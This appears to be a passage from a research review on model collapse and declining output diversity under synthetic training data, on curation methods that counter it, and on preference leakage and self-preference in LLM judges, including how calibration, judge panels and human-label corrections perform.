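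Newer models generally gave more varied answers in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is the best evidence against the idea that each generation can provide a narrower range of information than the last. Even GPT-5, the most varied model, fell short of an ordinary web search, with an average diversity of 2,621 compared with 3,110 for up to 40 pages of Google results on each topic. Giving models search results made their answers more varied. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

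The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model that makes more things up can appear more varied. This might explain part of the small models' advantage. Wright and colleagues also chose their additional topics from subjects with reasonably good English Wikipedia articles, which leaves out the obscure subjects where tail loss would probably appear first.

Other researchers have asked whether models are becoming more like one another, or more repetitive. Patel and colleagues compared how different companies' models answered the same prompts. They measured the distance between the answers' embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that Vu and colleagues also used. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures of meaning and of features such as vocabulary, layout and opening phrases. They collected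 at least 30 answers to each prompt from every model, so they could also test how much a model repeats itself.

Two further studies used narrower tests. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured how often models select the same sentences from a text. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, analysed the grammar of opening paragraphs that models wrote for news stories.

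| Study | Models | What it measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 68, from March 2023 to July 2026 | Distance between companies, unusual uses for objects | About 0.50 to below 0.40 |
| Patel and colleagues | 67 of the same models | Distance between companies, requests from real users | About 0.34 to just above 0.32 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 15 open models, 2024 to 2026 | Distance between models, whole answers | Down 10.0% |
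| Qiu and colleagues | The same 15 | Distance between models, sentence by sentence | Up 9.6% |
| Qiu and colleagues | The same 15 | Distance between one model's answers to the same prompt | Down on 17 of the 22 measures that changed |
| Nakayashiki and Watanabe | Pairs from 2024 and from 2026 | Agreement on which sentences to select | 0.056 to 0.178 |
| Gude and colleagues | Models from 2023 and newer ones | Variety of grammar and word types | Lower |

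The results conflict less than they seem to. Patel and colleagues used embeddings of whole answers, and on that measure Qiu and colleagues also found models growing more alike. But these embeddings mostly reflect the general subject of an answer. People's ratings of how similar pairs of answers were in meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with sentence-by-sentence matching, which showed models becoming less alike. Of the 21 measures that changed, 14 also showed models becoming less alike.

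The finding that each model repeats itself more is also compatible with the rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues found. They worded their prompts 200 different ways, while Qiu and colleagues repeated exactly the same question. A newer model may draw on a wider range of facts when the prompt changes and still give nearly the same answer when it doesn't.

That kind of repetition may not mean that the alternatives have disappeared. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues called the similarity of models' answers the "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form just two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 50 answers from each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the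 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%. There were also many less common images, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles, though many of these came from answers that listed several metaphors.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects they tried, and that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Models can therefore still give rare answers, but they seldom do. This scarcity could affect later models, because people publish and reuse default answers more readily than rare ones.

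They also raised a more basic objection. Jiang and colleagues treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas exceeded it simply because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell whether it is unusually high. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, which did include a human comparison, agreement between two human readers on sentences was only 0.040, lower than for either generation of models.

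None of these studies can show that synthetic data caused the changes. Gude and colleagues compared older base models with newer instruction-tuned models, and the two groups needed different prompts. Instruction tuning is therefore a plausible explanation for the changes they found. A shift in journalism is unlikely to explain them, because the human news stories in the study hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

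Qiu and colleagues found direct evidence for such an effect when they followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the later stages of training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference optimisation, so a single pass through ordinary training can make models more alike. Separating this from the effect of recycled text would require two models that differ only in the share of synthetic text in their training data, and none of these studies had such a pair.

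### Vicuna on two leaderboards

There is much less evidence of preference leakage outside controlled experiments, but Li and colleagues found that the conditions for it are common. The benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as the judge, and all included models trained on the output of GPT models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Several research papers also used the same model, or related ones, both to write training data and to judge the results.

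To see whether this affected rankings, Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0 with the human votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Three Vicuna models, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with the GPT-4 judge than with human voters. The judge itself, a preview version of GPT-4, ranked 1.00 place higher. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage has a substantial effect on real leaderboards, and a larger one than self-preference.

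The models are too few and the changes in rank too small to support that conclusion. An average gain of 1.33 places across three models is a net gain of four places, and the figure for self-preference comes from one model moving one place. Even if all three Vicuna models moved up, that would happen by chance one time in eight if each were equally likely to rise or fall. They are also versions of the same system with similar training data, so they count as fewer than three independent cases.

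Leaderboard rank is a poor measure of a judge's bias. Where scores are close together, a difference of one percentage point can move a model several places, but the same difference may not move a model whose score is far from the others. A model already near the top, as GPT-4 probably was, can rise only a few places however much the judge favours it.

The comparison also lacks a baseline. The two leaderboards use different questions as well as different judges, so many models with no connection to GPT-4 probably shift by a place or two between them. Li and colleagues did not report how far those models moved. They say rejudging every entry with other models would cost too much. The result is consistent with the leakage they measured in controlled experiments, but it would look much the same without leakage.

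## Trials of data curation

OpenAI could filter goblins out of its training data because its staff knew which words to look for. Developers usually know less when they curate data, which means choosing, weighting or editing it before training. They may not know which answers are wrong, which pages a model wrote, or which rare cases are about to disappear. The curation methods researchers have tried differ mainly in how much of this someone has to find out first.

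### Checking answers before reuse

Feng and colleagues tested their theory of verifiers on the small transformer that computes the eigenvalues of matrices. The generator had learned from 200,000 solved examples, and about 20% of its answers came within 1% of the truth. It then produced answers for up to 10 million new matrices, and the researchers trained student models on those answers. Even with 10 million unchecked answers, a student did worse than the generator. When a program kept only the answers within 1% of the truth, the student's accuracy nearly doubled.

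They then weakened the check by randomly accepting a fixed share of the wrong answers. The student still beat the generator until that share passed roughly half, at which point about two thirds of the accepted answers were wrong. The theory for questions with two possible answers is stricter and requires most accepted answers to be correct. A likely reason for the difference is that wrong eigenvalues err in many different directions, so they don't overwhelm the right ones as a single shared mistake would.

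Real verifiers seldom make random mistakes, and a second experiment shows why that matters. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. They selected 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries in several ways, trained new copies of Llama 2 on them, and scored the copies by how many words their summaries shared with human ones.

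Selecting by overlap with the human summaries worked best. A student trained on the top 12.5% outperformed one trained on the complete set of human summaries. Keeping the summaries that were most predictable under the generator's own probabilities also produced a student better than the generator. But selection by a fine-tuned Llama 3 worked only about as well as random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama 2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a weak correlation between Llama 3's scores and the quality of Llama 2's text.

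This fits the theory, in which a verifier's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well the students will perform. A developer can instead use a small sample with known answers to measure how often the verifier accepts good and bad outputs. In these experiments, the theory's threshold, calculated from those rates, closely tracked the students' final performance.

Self-selection succeeded, but the experiment lasted only one round. The generator had also trained on only an eighth of the articles, so the selected summaries came with human-written articles that it had not seen in training.

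### Models that review their own work

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) followed self-selection for five rounds in four code-writing models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection. One fixed rule accepted any program that Python could compile, and another limited length and repetition. In self-review, the model kept either the quarter of its programs that were most predictable to it or the quarter that it rated most clearly as good rather than bad.

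The table gives the share of attempts that passed the tests in HumanEval+, a set of programming exercises. The last two columns show the rule of each kind that ended with the highest share.

| Model | Start | Round 5, no review | Round 5, fixed rule | Round 5, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
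| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point under every rule. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training loops need checks from outside the model, but these scores only weakly support that. Three of the four models ended highest with self-review. On a second set of exercises, MBPP+, two models did better with no review than with either of the rules in the table. The fixed rules were also easy to satisfy, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. None of the rules involved testing the programs' output, which is the outside check that developers of code models would most naturally use.

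The selected programs are better evidence against self-review. By the fifth round, 33.4% of the Qwen model's unreviewed programs ran successfully, compared with 89.8% of those that passed the compile check and 32.0% of those the model chose itself. The model had rejected three quarters of its programs without improving the success rate. In the clearest case, a model's ratings of its own programs rose while its test results fell. Song and colleagues also prove that if a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, selecting by that score is equivalent to not selecting.

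Another form of self-grading is to generate several answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The majority of nine answers is then right 27% of the time. If a student model learns to give the right answer at that same rate, the majority of its own nine answers is right only 6% of the time. If the first model is right 60% of the time instead, the same two rounds of voting raise accuracy to 73% and then 94%. Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and reinforces its mistakes on the others. Agreement among the answers increases in both cases, so it isn't evidence that accuracy is improving.

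### Down-weighting text that looks synthetic

Much of the text on the web has no correct answer to check, but a developer can still try to judge who wrote it. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a small classifier on text by people and by 27 language models. For each document, the classifier estimates a probability q that a model wrote it. They then drew a training set at random, giving each document a weight proportional to

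(1 − q)^b,

where b is at least 1, and larger values favour human-looking text more strongly. With b = 1, a document with q = 0.9 turns up a ninth as often as one with q = 0.1. No document could appear more than ten times.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). In one version of the loop, each round combined the original Wikipedia text with an equal amount of text from the latest model. After nine rounds, GPT-2's perplexity was 4% or 26% lower with weighting than with training on everything, depending on how they sampled its text. For SmolLM2, the reduction was about 2%. These gains are mostly small, partly because the human text in every round limited the damage. In a loop without human text, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 59 under ordinary sampling.

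The weighted models also did slightly better than models trained on the human text alone, which Drayson and colleagues take as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. However, their method drew 1.5 training examples per document in the pool, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

A detector's mistakes matter more as synthetic text becomes more common. The classifier was right about 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text, but 86% of the time on subjects and GPT-4 text it had not seen in training. Suppose it is wrong 14% of the time on both human and synthetic documents, and a developer discards everything it flags. Synthetic text then makes up 14% of the remaining documents if half the original pool was synthetic, and 59% if 90% of the pool was.

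The developer also loses 14% of the human documents, which are probably not a random sample. Formulaic writing, such as contracts and clinical notes, is more likely to look synthetic, so a filter meant to protect the tail could remove part of it. Weighting reduces the harm because a wrongly flagged document appears less often in training instead of being removed. Even a perfect filter for visible signs of machine writing could miss the hidden traits that pass between models in subliminal learning.

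### Screening a whole corpus

Errors on single documents partly cancel out if the goal is only to judge how contaminated a collection is. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole corpus on three measures: the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly its rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They put the three values in a vector f and calculate

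s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the same measures in text that predates widespread AI writing. The score rises as the combination of values becomes more unusual for human text.

The score ranked test corpora by contamination level, and it was almost as accurate when the synthetic text came from a model family that had not been used to develop the method. Setting the alarm threshold was harder, because a simple threshold flagged clean text four times as often as intended. The researchers needed a separate set of human text to bring false alarms close to the target for legal, clinical and other specialised writing.

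It is still unclear whether screening improves the resulting model. When Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned models on the contaminated text, they found that contamination did not reduce accuracy, so there was no loss for pruning to reverse. They did find a risk in pruning a larger share of the text than was actually synthetic. All the tests were small, and none used text from repeated rounds of training.

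### How much weight real data should get

A developer who knows which data are real still has to decide how heavily to weight them. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) studies a loop in which each round combines a fresh batch of real data with a batch from the latest model, and earlier batches are no longer available. When the two batches are the same size, the best weight for the real one is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

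The mean of a Gaussian shows where this number comes from. Let v be the expected squared error of an estimate from one real batch, and w the weight on real data. After many rounds, the error V satisfies

V = w²v + (1 − w)²(V + v).

The first term is the sampling error of the real batch. The second contains the previous model's error and the sampling error of its synthetic batch. Solving for V and choosing w to minimise it gives w² + w − 1 = 0, so w is 0.618. The error is then 0.618v, compared with 0.667v for equal weights and v for the real batch alone.

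Weighting matters much more when synthetic data dominate. If they outnumber real data 99 to 1, weighting every item equally leaves an error of about 0.50v. The best weight gives the real 1% of the data about 10% of the influence and cuts the error to about 0.10v. He and colleagues prove that equal weighting is never optimal and can be arbitrarily inefficient, and extend the analysis to a broad class of regression models. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same golden-ratio weight for regressions with enough parameters to fit their training data exactly.

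Synthetic data help in this loop because they carry information from real batches that the developer no longer has. He and colleagues mention privacy laws that limit how long a company may keep personal data. A developer who may keep old data can simply average real batches. Averaging just two gives an error of 0.5v, which is lower than the golden-ratio result for batches of equal size. The synthetic source must also keep learning from fresh real data, unlike the fixed, flawed source that Dohmatob and colleagues studied.

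In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to choose data points that move an estimate back towards the one obtained from good data. The network first needs examples labelled good or bad, and the method is designed for simple statistical distributions, so it is far from ready for use on web text.

### Keeping what surprises the model

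Labels that mark text as written by a person or a model become less reliable as people and models write more text together. In *Learning by Surprise* (2024, published in an ACM journal in 2026), Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't use these labels. Before each round of training, the developer uses the current model to calculate the perplexity of every document in the pool, then trains the model on the 1,000 least predictable documents (those with the highest perplexity). The idea is that predictable documents only reinforce the model's existing predictions.

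The experiment ran for ten rounds with four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The pool began with 15,000 human-written Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts. In every round, the model continued 1,000 human-written openings, and these continuations were added to the pool. When Llama 2 trained only on its latest continuations, its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages fell by 23%. By the fifth round, its text about a Bulgarian church just repeated the words "The church is a".

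Training on the most surprising documents prevented most of this damage. The variety of words stayed close to that from training on randomly chosen human documents, and accuracy on the passage endings was slightly higher. The model also spread its predictions over more possible next words than under any other method tested.

The method worked without labels but needed human text. Nearly all the documents it selected were human-written, so in this experiment it worked much like a detector. The few synthetic documents it chose came mostly from early rounds, before the output deteriorated. A separate test by Gambetta and colleagues gives better evidence that surprise itself matters. They sorted 10,000 synthetic documents into ten groups by perplexity and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on each group. The more surprising groups made the model's predictions less concentrated on a few words, although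 human text did less damage than synthetic text overall.

These results seem to contradict those of Feng and colleagues, who improved a model by training it on the summaries its predecessor had selected as most predictable, but the goals differed. A predictable summary is more likely to match what a professional would write, so choosing predictable summaries can raise accuracy in a single round, but doing so repeatedly narrows the range of text the model produces.

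Selecting for surprise could also keep noise, because random characters, badly scanned pages and some false statements would have very high perplexity. Gambetta and colleagues found that the most surprising synthetic documents were coherent, but their pool contained no deliberate noise. They suggest an upper limit on perplexity, which would exclude random text but would not separate a false statement from a true but little-known fact if both had the same perplexity. Their example of an unsurprising document, with a perplexity of 1.6, is about the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The text scores low because it is familiar to the model, which doesn't make it a poor document.

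In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) tested a close variant of the method in a loop without human documents. In each of six rounds, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote 80 documents, and the next version trained on 40 of them. One selection rule kept the documents in which the model was least certain of the next word. Compared with random selection, this rule did not significantly increase vocabulary or distinct phrases, nor did it significantly reduce repetition. After one round of fine-tuning, the spread of the uncertainty scores had shrunk from 2.17 bits to 0.13, so the scores barely distinguished one document from another.

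Mitchell's alternative uses only the text. At each position i in a document of n words, a program finds Λᵢ, the length of the shortest run of words starting there that has not already appeared earlier in the document. The score is

H = n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ).

Repeated phrases lengthen the runs and lower the score. Compared with random selection, keeping the highest-scoring documents gave the final model 42% more distinct three-word phrases, a 30% larger vocabulary, and 19% less repetition. Scoring a document takes less than a hundredth of a second.

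The new rule did not select obvious gibberish. GPT-4o mini, which was not told the source of the final documents, rated their coherence at 2.35 out of 5, compared with 2.20 for random selection. But the rule only slowed the loss of variety, and accuracy on the same passage-ending test fell from 73% to about 65% under all three rules. The significance tests compare documents from only one sequence of models per rule, so they don't show how much a second sequence would differ, although the ranking was the same with a 3-billion-parameter model.

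### Editing human text

A developer can have a model change a few words in human documents instead of choosing between finished ones. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) describes a method in which a language model calculates the probability of each token in a human text given the tokens before it. The model keeps each token whose probability is below a threshold p and draws a new token to replace each one at or above p.

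The rule keeps the words that a model would be least likely to write, so unusual names and phrases survive. Generating a whole document does not protect them. The paper presents the method as a way to prevent collapse while improving performance. The claim about collapse is plausible because every edited document stays close to a human original.

The same closeness limits how much new material the method can add. If the model draws replacements from its unmodified probabilities, it picks the original token again at least a fraction p of the time, so with a threshold of p = 0.99 it changes at most 1% of the tokens it reconsiders. Each change also replaces a high-probability token with a low-probability one, which can introduce an error into a familiar fact. The method also needs a supply of human text, and it would preserve rare mistakes in that text along with rare facts.

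### Forecasting the loss of a rare case

None of these methods lets a developer predict whether a planned loop will lose something important. Running the loop many times would show the risk, but would require training a new model in every round of every run. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) estimates the risk mainly from separate single rounds.

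Each training set in their loops has 128 examples, a mix of new real data and output from the latest model. If a rare case makes up 5% of the real data, a set contains about six examples of it. The researchers count a loop as a failure if, after six rounds, the model produces typical examples of the rare case at less than half their proper rate.

The forecast treats chance and learning separately. From how often the current model produces the rare case, the researchers can calculate the probability of every possible count in the next training set. To find out how a model responds to each count, they train many separate models for one round, on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and record what each produces. Combining the two gives the probability of moving from any count to any other in one round, and applying those probabilities six times gives the risk over the whole loop.

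Zhang and colleagues finalized their forecasts before running full loops to check them. For nine of ten kinds of model trained on simple two-dimensional data, the predicted risk was off by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard type of diffusion model, it was off by 16 points because the model's response to the same count changed over successive rounds. A short test over several rounds revealed this drift.

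They also tried the method on small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare case. After six rounds of one loop, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. Only counting bags would not have revealed this loss, because a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags.

Using this method on a language model would be much harder. Someone would have to name each rare case beforehand and recognise it reliably, and text contains countless rare subjects and expressions. Training many separate models also takes far more compute with billions of tokens than with 128 examples. A developer could more realistically apply the method to a few known cases, such as a minority dialect, in a small fine-tuning loop.

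### Requirements and weaknesses compared

The table compares the methods for selecting and weighting data, along with the forecast.

| Method | Information needed | Cost | Largest test | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verifier | Known answers or a suitable judge | One check per output | 7 billion parameters, one round | The verifier misses this generator's mistakes |
| Self-review | Nothing from outside | Four outputs written and scored for each one kept | 7 billion parameters, five rounds | Scores stop separating good from bad |
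| Detector weighting | Labelled human and synthetic text | One pass of a small classifier | 360 million parameters, nine rounds | Unfamiliar generators escape and formulaic human text loses weight |
| Corpus score | Human text from before widespread AI writing | One pass of three small models | Small English corpora, one round | Pruning removes too much human text |
| Weighting by origin | Known origin and fresh real data | Almost none | Statistical models | Wrong labels give synthetic data too much weight |
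| Selection by surprise | The model's probabilities and a pool with human text | Scoring the whole pool every round | 8 billion parameters, ten rounds | Noise scores highly, and scores bunch together without human text |
| Text-only novelty score | The text alone | Under a hundredth of a second per document | 8 billion parameters, six rounds | Skills decline even where variety lasts longer |
| Risk forecast | A way to recognise each rare case | Many single-round training runs | Small images, six rounds | The model's response changes between rounds |

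## Trials of fairer judging

After a student model has been trained, curating its training data can no longer prevent a judge from favouring it. The remaining options are to change the judge's instructions, use a different judge, or correct the verdicts afterwards. Testing these options requires a standard independent of the judge, so most of the trials below use human verdicts or an answer key.

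### Counting errors in each direction

Li and colleagues tried five remedies on pairs of answers from three public datasets in which people had already picked the better answer. GPT-4 was the judge, and each pair set an answer from a "student" model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, against a rival's answer. They measured the judge's Error Bias, which is the rate at which it chose the student's answer when people had preferred the rival's, minus the rate at which it chose the rival's when people had preferred the student's.

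Suppose people preferred the rival in 200 pairs and the student in another 200. The judge wrongly picks the student in 60 of the rival's wins and the rival in 24 of the student's. The Error Bias is 30% − 12%, or 18 percentage points. Guessing can produce a false bias in the preference leakage score but not in Error Bias, because a judge that errs at the same rate in both directions has an Error Bias of zero.

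| Remedy | What it does | Error Bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.8 |
| Prompting | Warns the judge against favouring itself | 18.3 |
| Chain of thought | Has the judge reason step by step before deciding | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the prompts or answers | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration | Applies one correction to every verdict | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | Applies a correction suited to each kind of comparison | 7.3 |

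Only contextual calibration made a large difference. Li and colleagues give neither the number of pairs nor margins of error. With 200 pairs on each side, as in the example, a single Error Bias would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the other four results may be no different from those of doing nothing.

It is also unclear how much of the original 17.8 points was leakage. The main text requires only that one answer in each pair come from a student of GPT-4, but according to the appendix, GPT-4 wrote the other. If so, the figure mixes leakage with self-preference. There was also no comparison with an unrelated judge, which might have made some of the same errors.

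Both calibration methods estimate the judge's bias on a held-out set of comparisons and subtract it from new verdicts. A simple version uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability that the student's answer is better. Suppose the held-out set shows that the judge's log-odds favour the student by 0.8 too much on writing questions and 0.1 too much on mathematics. A new writing verdict of 65% for the student has log-odds of 0.62. Subtracting 0.8 gives −0.18, or 45%, so the rival wins. A mathematics verdict of 60% falls only to 58%, so the student still wins.

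Auto-calibration would subtract the same average, 0.45, from both. The student would then still win the writing comparison with 54% but lose the mathematics one with 49%, leaving one mistake uncorrected and adding another. Li and colleagues don't explain why auto-calibration increased the bias, but a mismatch like this could be the cause. Contextual calibration avoids the mismatch only if the held-out comparisons resemble the new ones. It also requires someone to know which answers come from the related student.

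### Why paraphrasing failed

Paraphrasing raised the Error Bias slightly, whereas removing style from students' answers had nearly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini. The two tests differed in most respects. The style test used newer judges and students trained for the experiment, and its rewriter was instructed to neutralise one feature. A general paraphrase can change many words without changing the tone or layout.

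The measures also fall for different reasons. The leakage score falls whenever two judges disagree less about the students, which can happen because rewriting makes the answers more alike, whereas Error Bias falls only if the judge's mistakes become less lopsided when measured against human judgments. The people in the public datasets had also voted on the original answers, so if a paraphrase removed something they liked, the judge could no longer take it into account.

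*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that changing either the style of answers or a judge's later training can reduce self-preference. However, it used the verdicts of three other models as its standard, so it could miss a bias that those models shared with the judge.

### Judges from other families

The obvious remedy is to use a judge unrelated to any of the competitors. Awuni and colleagues tested panels containing a judge related to one competitor against a panel balanced across four model families, and the two kinds of panel reached different verdicts in 18.5% of comparisons. A judge from a competitor's own family gave it an average advantage of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a recent AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten.

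An unrelated judge can still be unreliable. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8%. If a judge has a steady preference and expresses it with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. A higher rate means that the judge's verdicts depend on the order of the answers.

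Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels position bias, but it also hides any family preference in pairs where the verdict changes with the order, because those pairs become ties. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the family advantage was 21.1 points. This isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected group in which some judges count more than others.

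In their story-ranking study, Nahhas and colleagues used a final judge that had taken no part in training. A smaller model that had learned from a larger one scored 0.771 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, while its teacher scored 0.577. The researchers suggest that the teacher had learned quirks of the training judge that the final judge did not reward. They acknowledge that their "leakage-free" label applies to the experiment and not to the models' pretraining data.

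### What a panel adds

A panel dilutes a bias that only one member has. If five judges count equally and one favours its student by 10 points, the average is off by 2 points. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The judges' quality contributed more to this improvement than the variety of families.

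Panels do much less about mistakes that their members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

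independent ones. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. However many similar judges one adds, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though identifying the best member requires human labels. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Errors were almost as correlated between families as within them. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

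Kohli measured judges' shared mistakes on questions with a standard answer, not favouritism towards students. Panels could therefore still reduce leakage, but the results show that agreement among judges from different companies is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

Giving less weight to judges that resemble each other or the model under test has so far worked little better than weighting judges by accuracy alone. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the first method to raise the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.2%. Weighting by accuracy alone gave 88.1%.

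### Answer keys and programs

A model judge can favor its own answers even when the criteria are clear. The rubric study also asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, which could have been settled in every case by running the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing program of its own as one by an unrelated model. Difficulty didn't explain the whole difference, since the ratio stayed above 7 in three of four difficulty bands.

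Many tasks have no such test. On HealthBench, where judges check medical conversations against human-written criteria, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4 points out of 100 higher than a five-model panel did, after adjusting for GPT-5's general leniency.

Reference answers are a weaker substitute for an executable check. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that handle images as well as text and found that adding a reference usually changed the size of their self-preference but did not remove it. A reference written by a model related to the judge can also reintroduce the preferences the two share. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, because models had supplied some of its correct answers.

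### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

A developer can also let a biased judge grade everything, have people grade a small random sample, and use the sample to correct the total. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It then reports a score of 66%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recovers the true share from the judge's error rates:

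true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the judge's score, q₁ the share of right answers it accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. Here that is 0.36/0.6, or 60%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also analyses a simpler method, prediction-powered inference. This method measures how much higher the judge's grades are than the human grades, on average, in the human-graded sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's overall score. If the judge's score on the sample is 6 points too high, an overall score of 66% becomes 60%.

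The correction removes bias but saves only a modest amount of human work. In the example, combining 10,000 machine grades with 200 human ones gives a margin of error of 5.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the 200 human grades alone. A refined version that weights the judge's grades optimally reduces the margin to 5.4 points, which would otherwise take about 320 human grades. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such method can cut the need for human labels by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

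To save labour, a developer might measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct another's score. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models, which may be false when there is leakage. Suppose two student models are each right 60% of the time, and one is related to the judge. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from both, but it accepts 30% of the related student's wrong answers and only 10% of the other student's. The raw scores are 66% and 58%. Correcting both with the error rates measured on the unrelated student gives 70% and 60%, so the related student's false lead grows from 8 percentage points to 10. Correcting each score with that student's own error rates gives 60% for both.

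Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in biology questions with an answer key. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but still far too large a lead.

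Mistral Large was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and corrections can do little to fix scores from such a weak judge. A Gemma 4 judge made nearly the same mistake, so the judge's relationship to the model it judged wasn't the main cause. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with margins of error, before relying on any corrected comparison.

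The sample can also be too small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference, its corrected tests kept false alarms near the intended rate, while tests on raw judge scores did not. Even 15 human grades, used alone, leave a margin of error of about 25 points in the example above.

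### Crossing two generators with two judges

A developer who can train student models can test for leakage directly by following the main experiment by Li and colleagues and adding human verdicts. In that experiment, two generators each judge both of the students trained on their data. The judges should see every pair of answers in both orders and without model names, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that labels alone shift scores. People compare a random sample of the same pairs, also without names.

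The table shows some possible results as the share of comparisons won by A's student.

| Judge A | Judge B | People | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | A's student is better, with no sign of leakage |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | Each judge favours its own student by 10 points |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | Only judge A favours its own student |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | Both judges favour A's student |
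| 70% | 60% | 70% | Judge B favours its own student or guesses more often |

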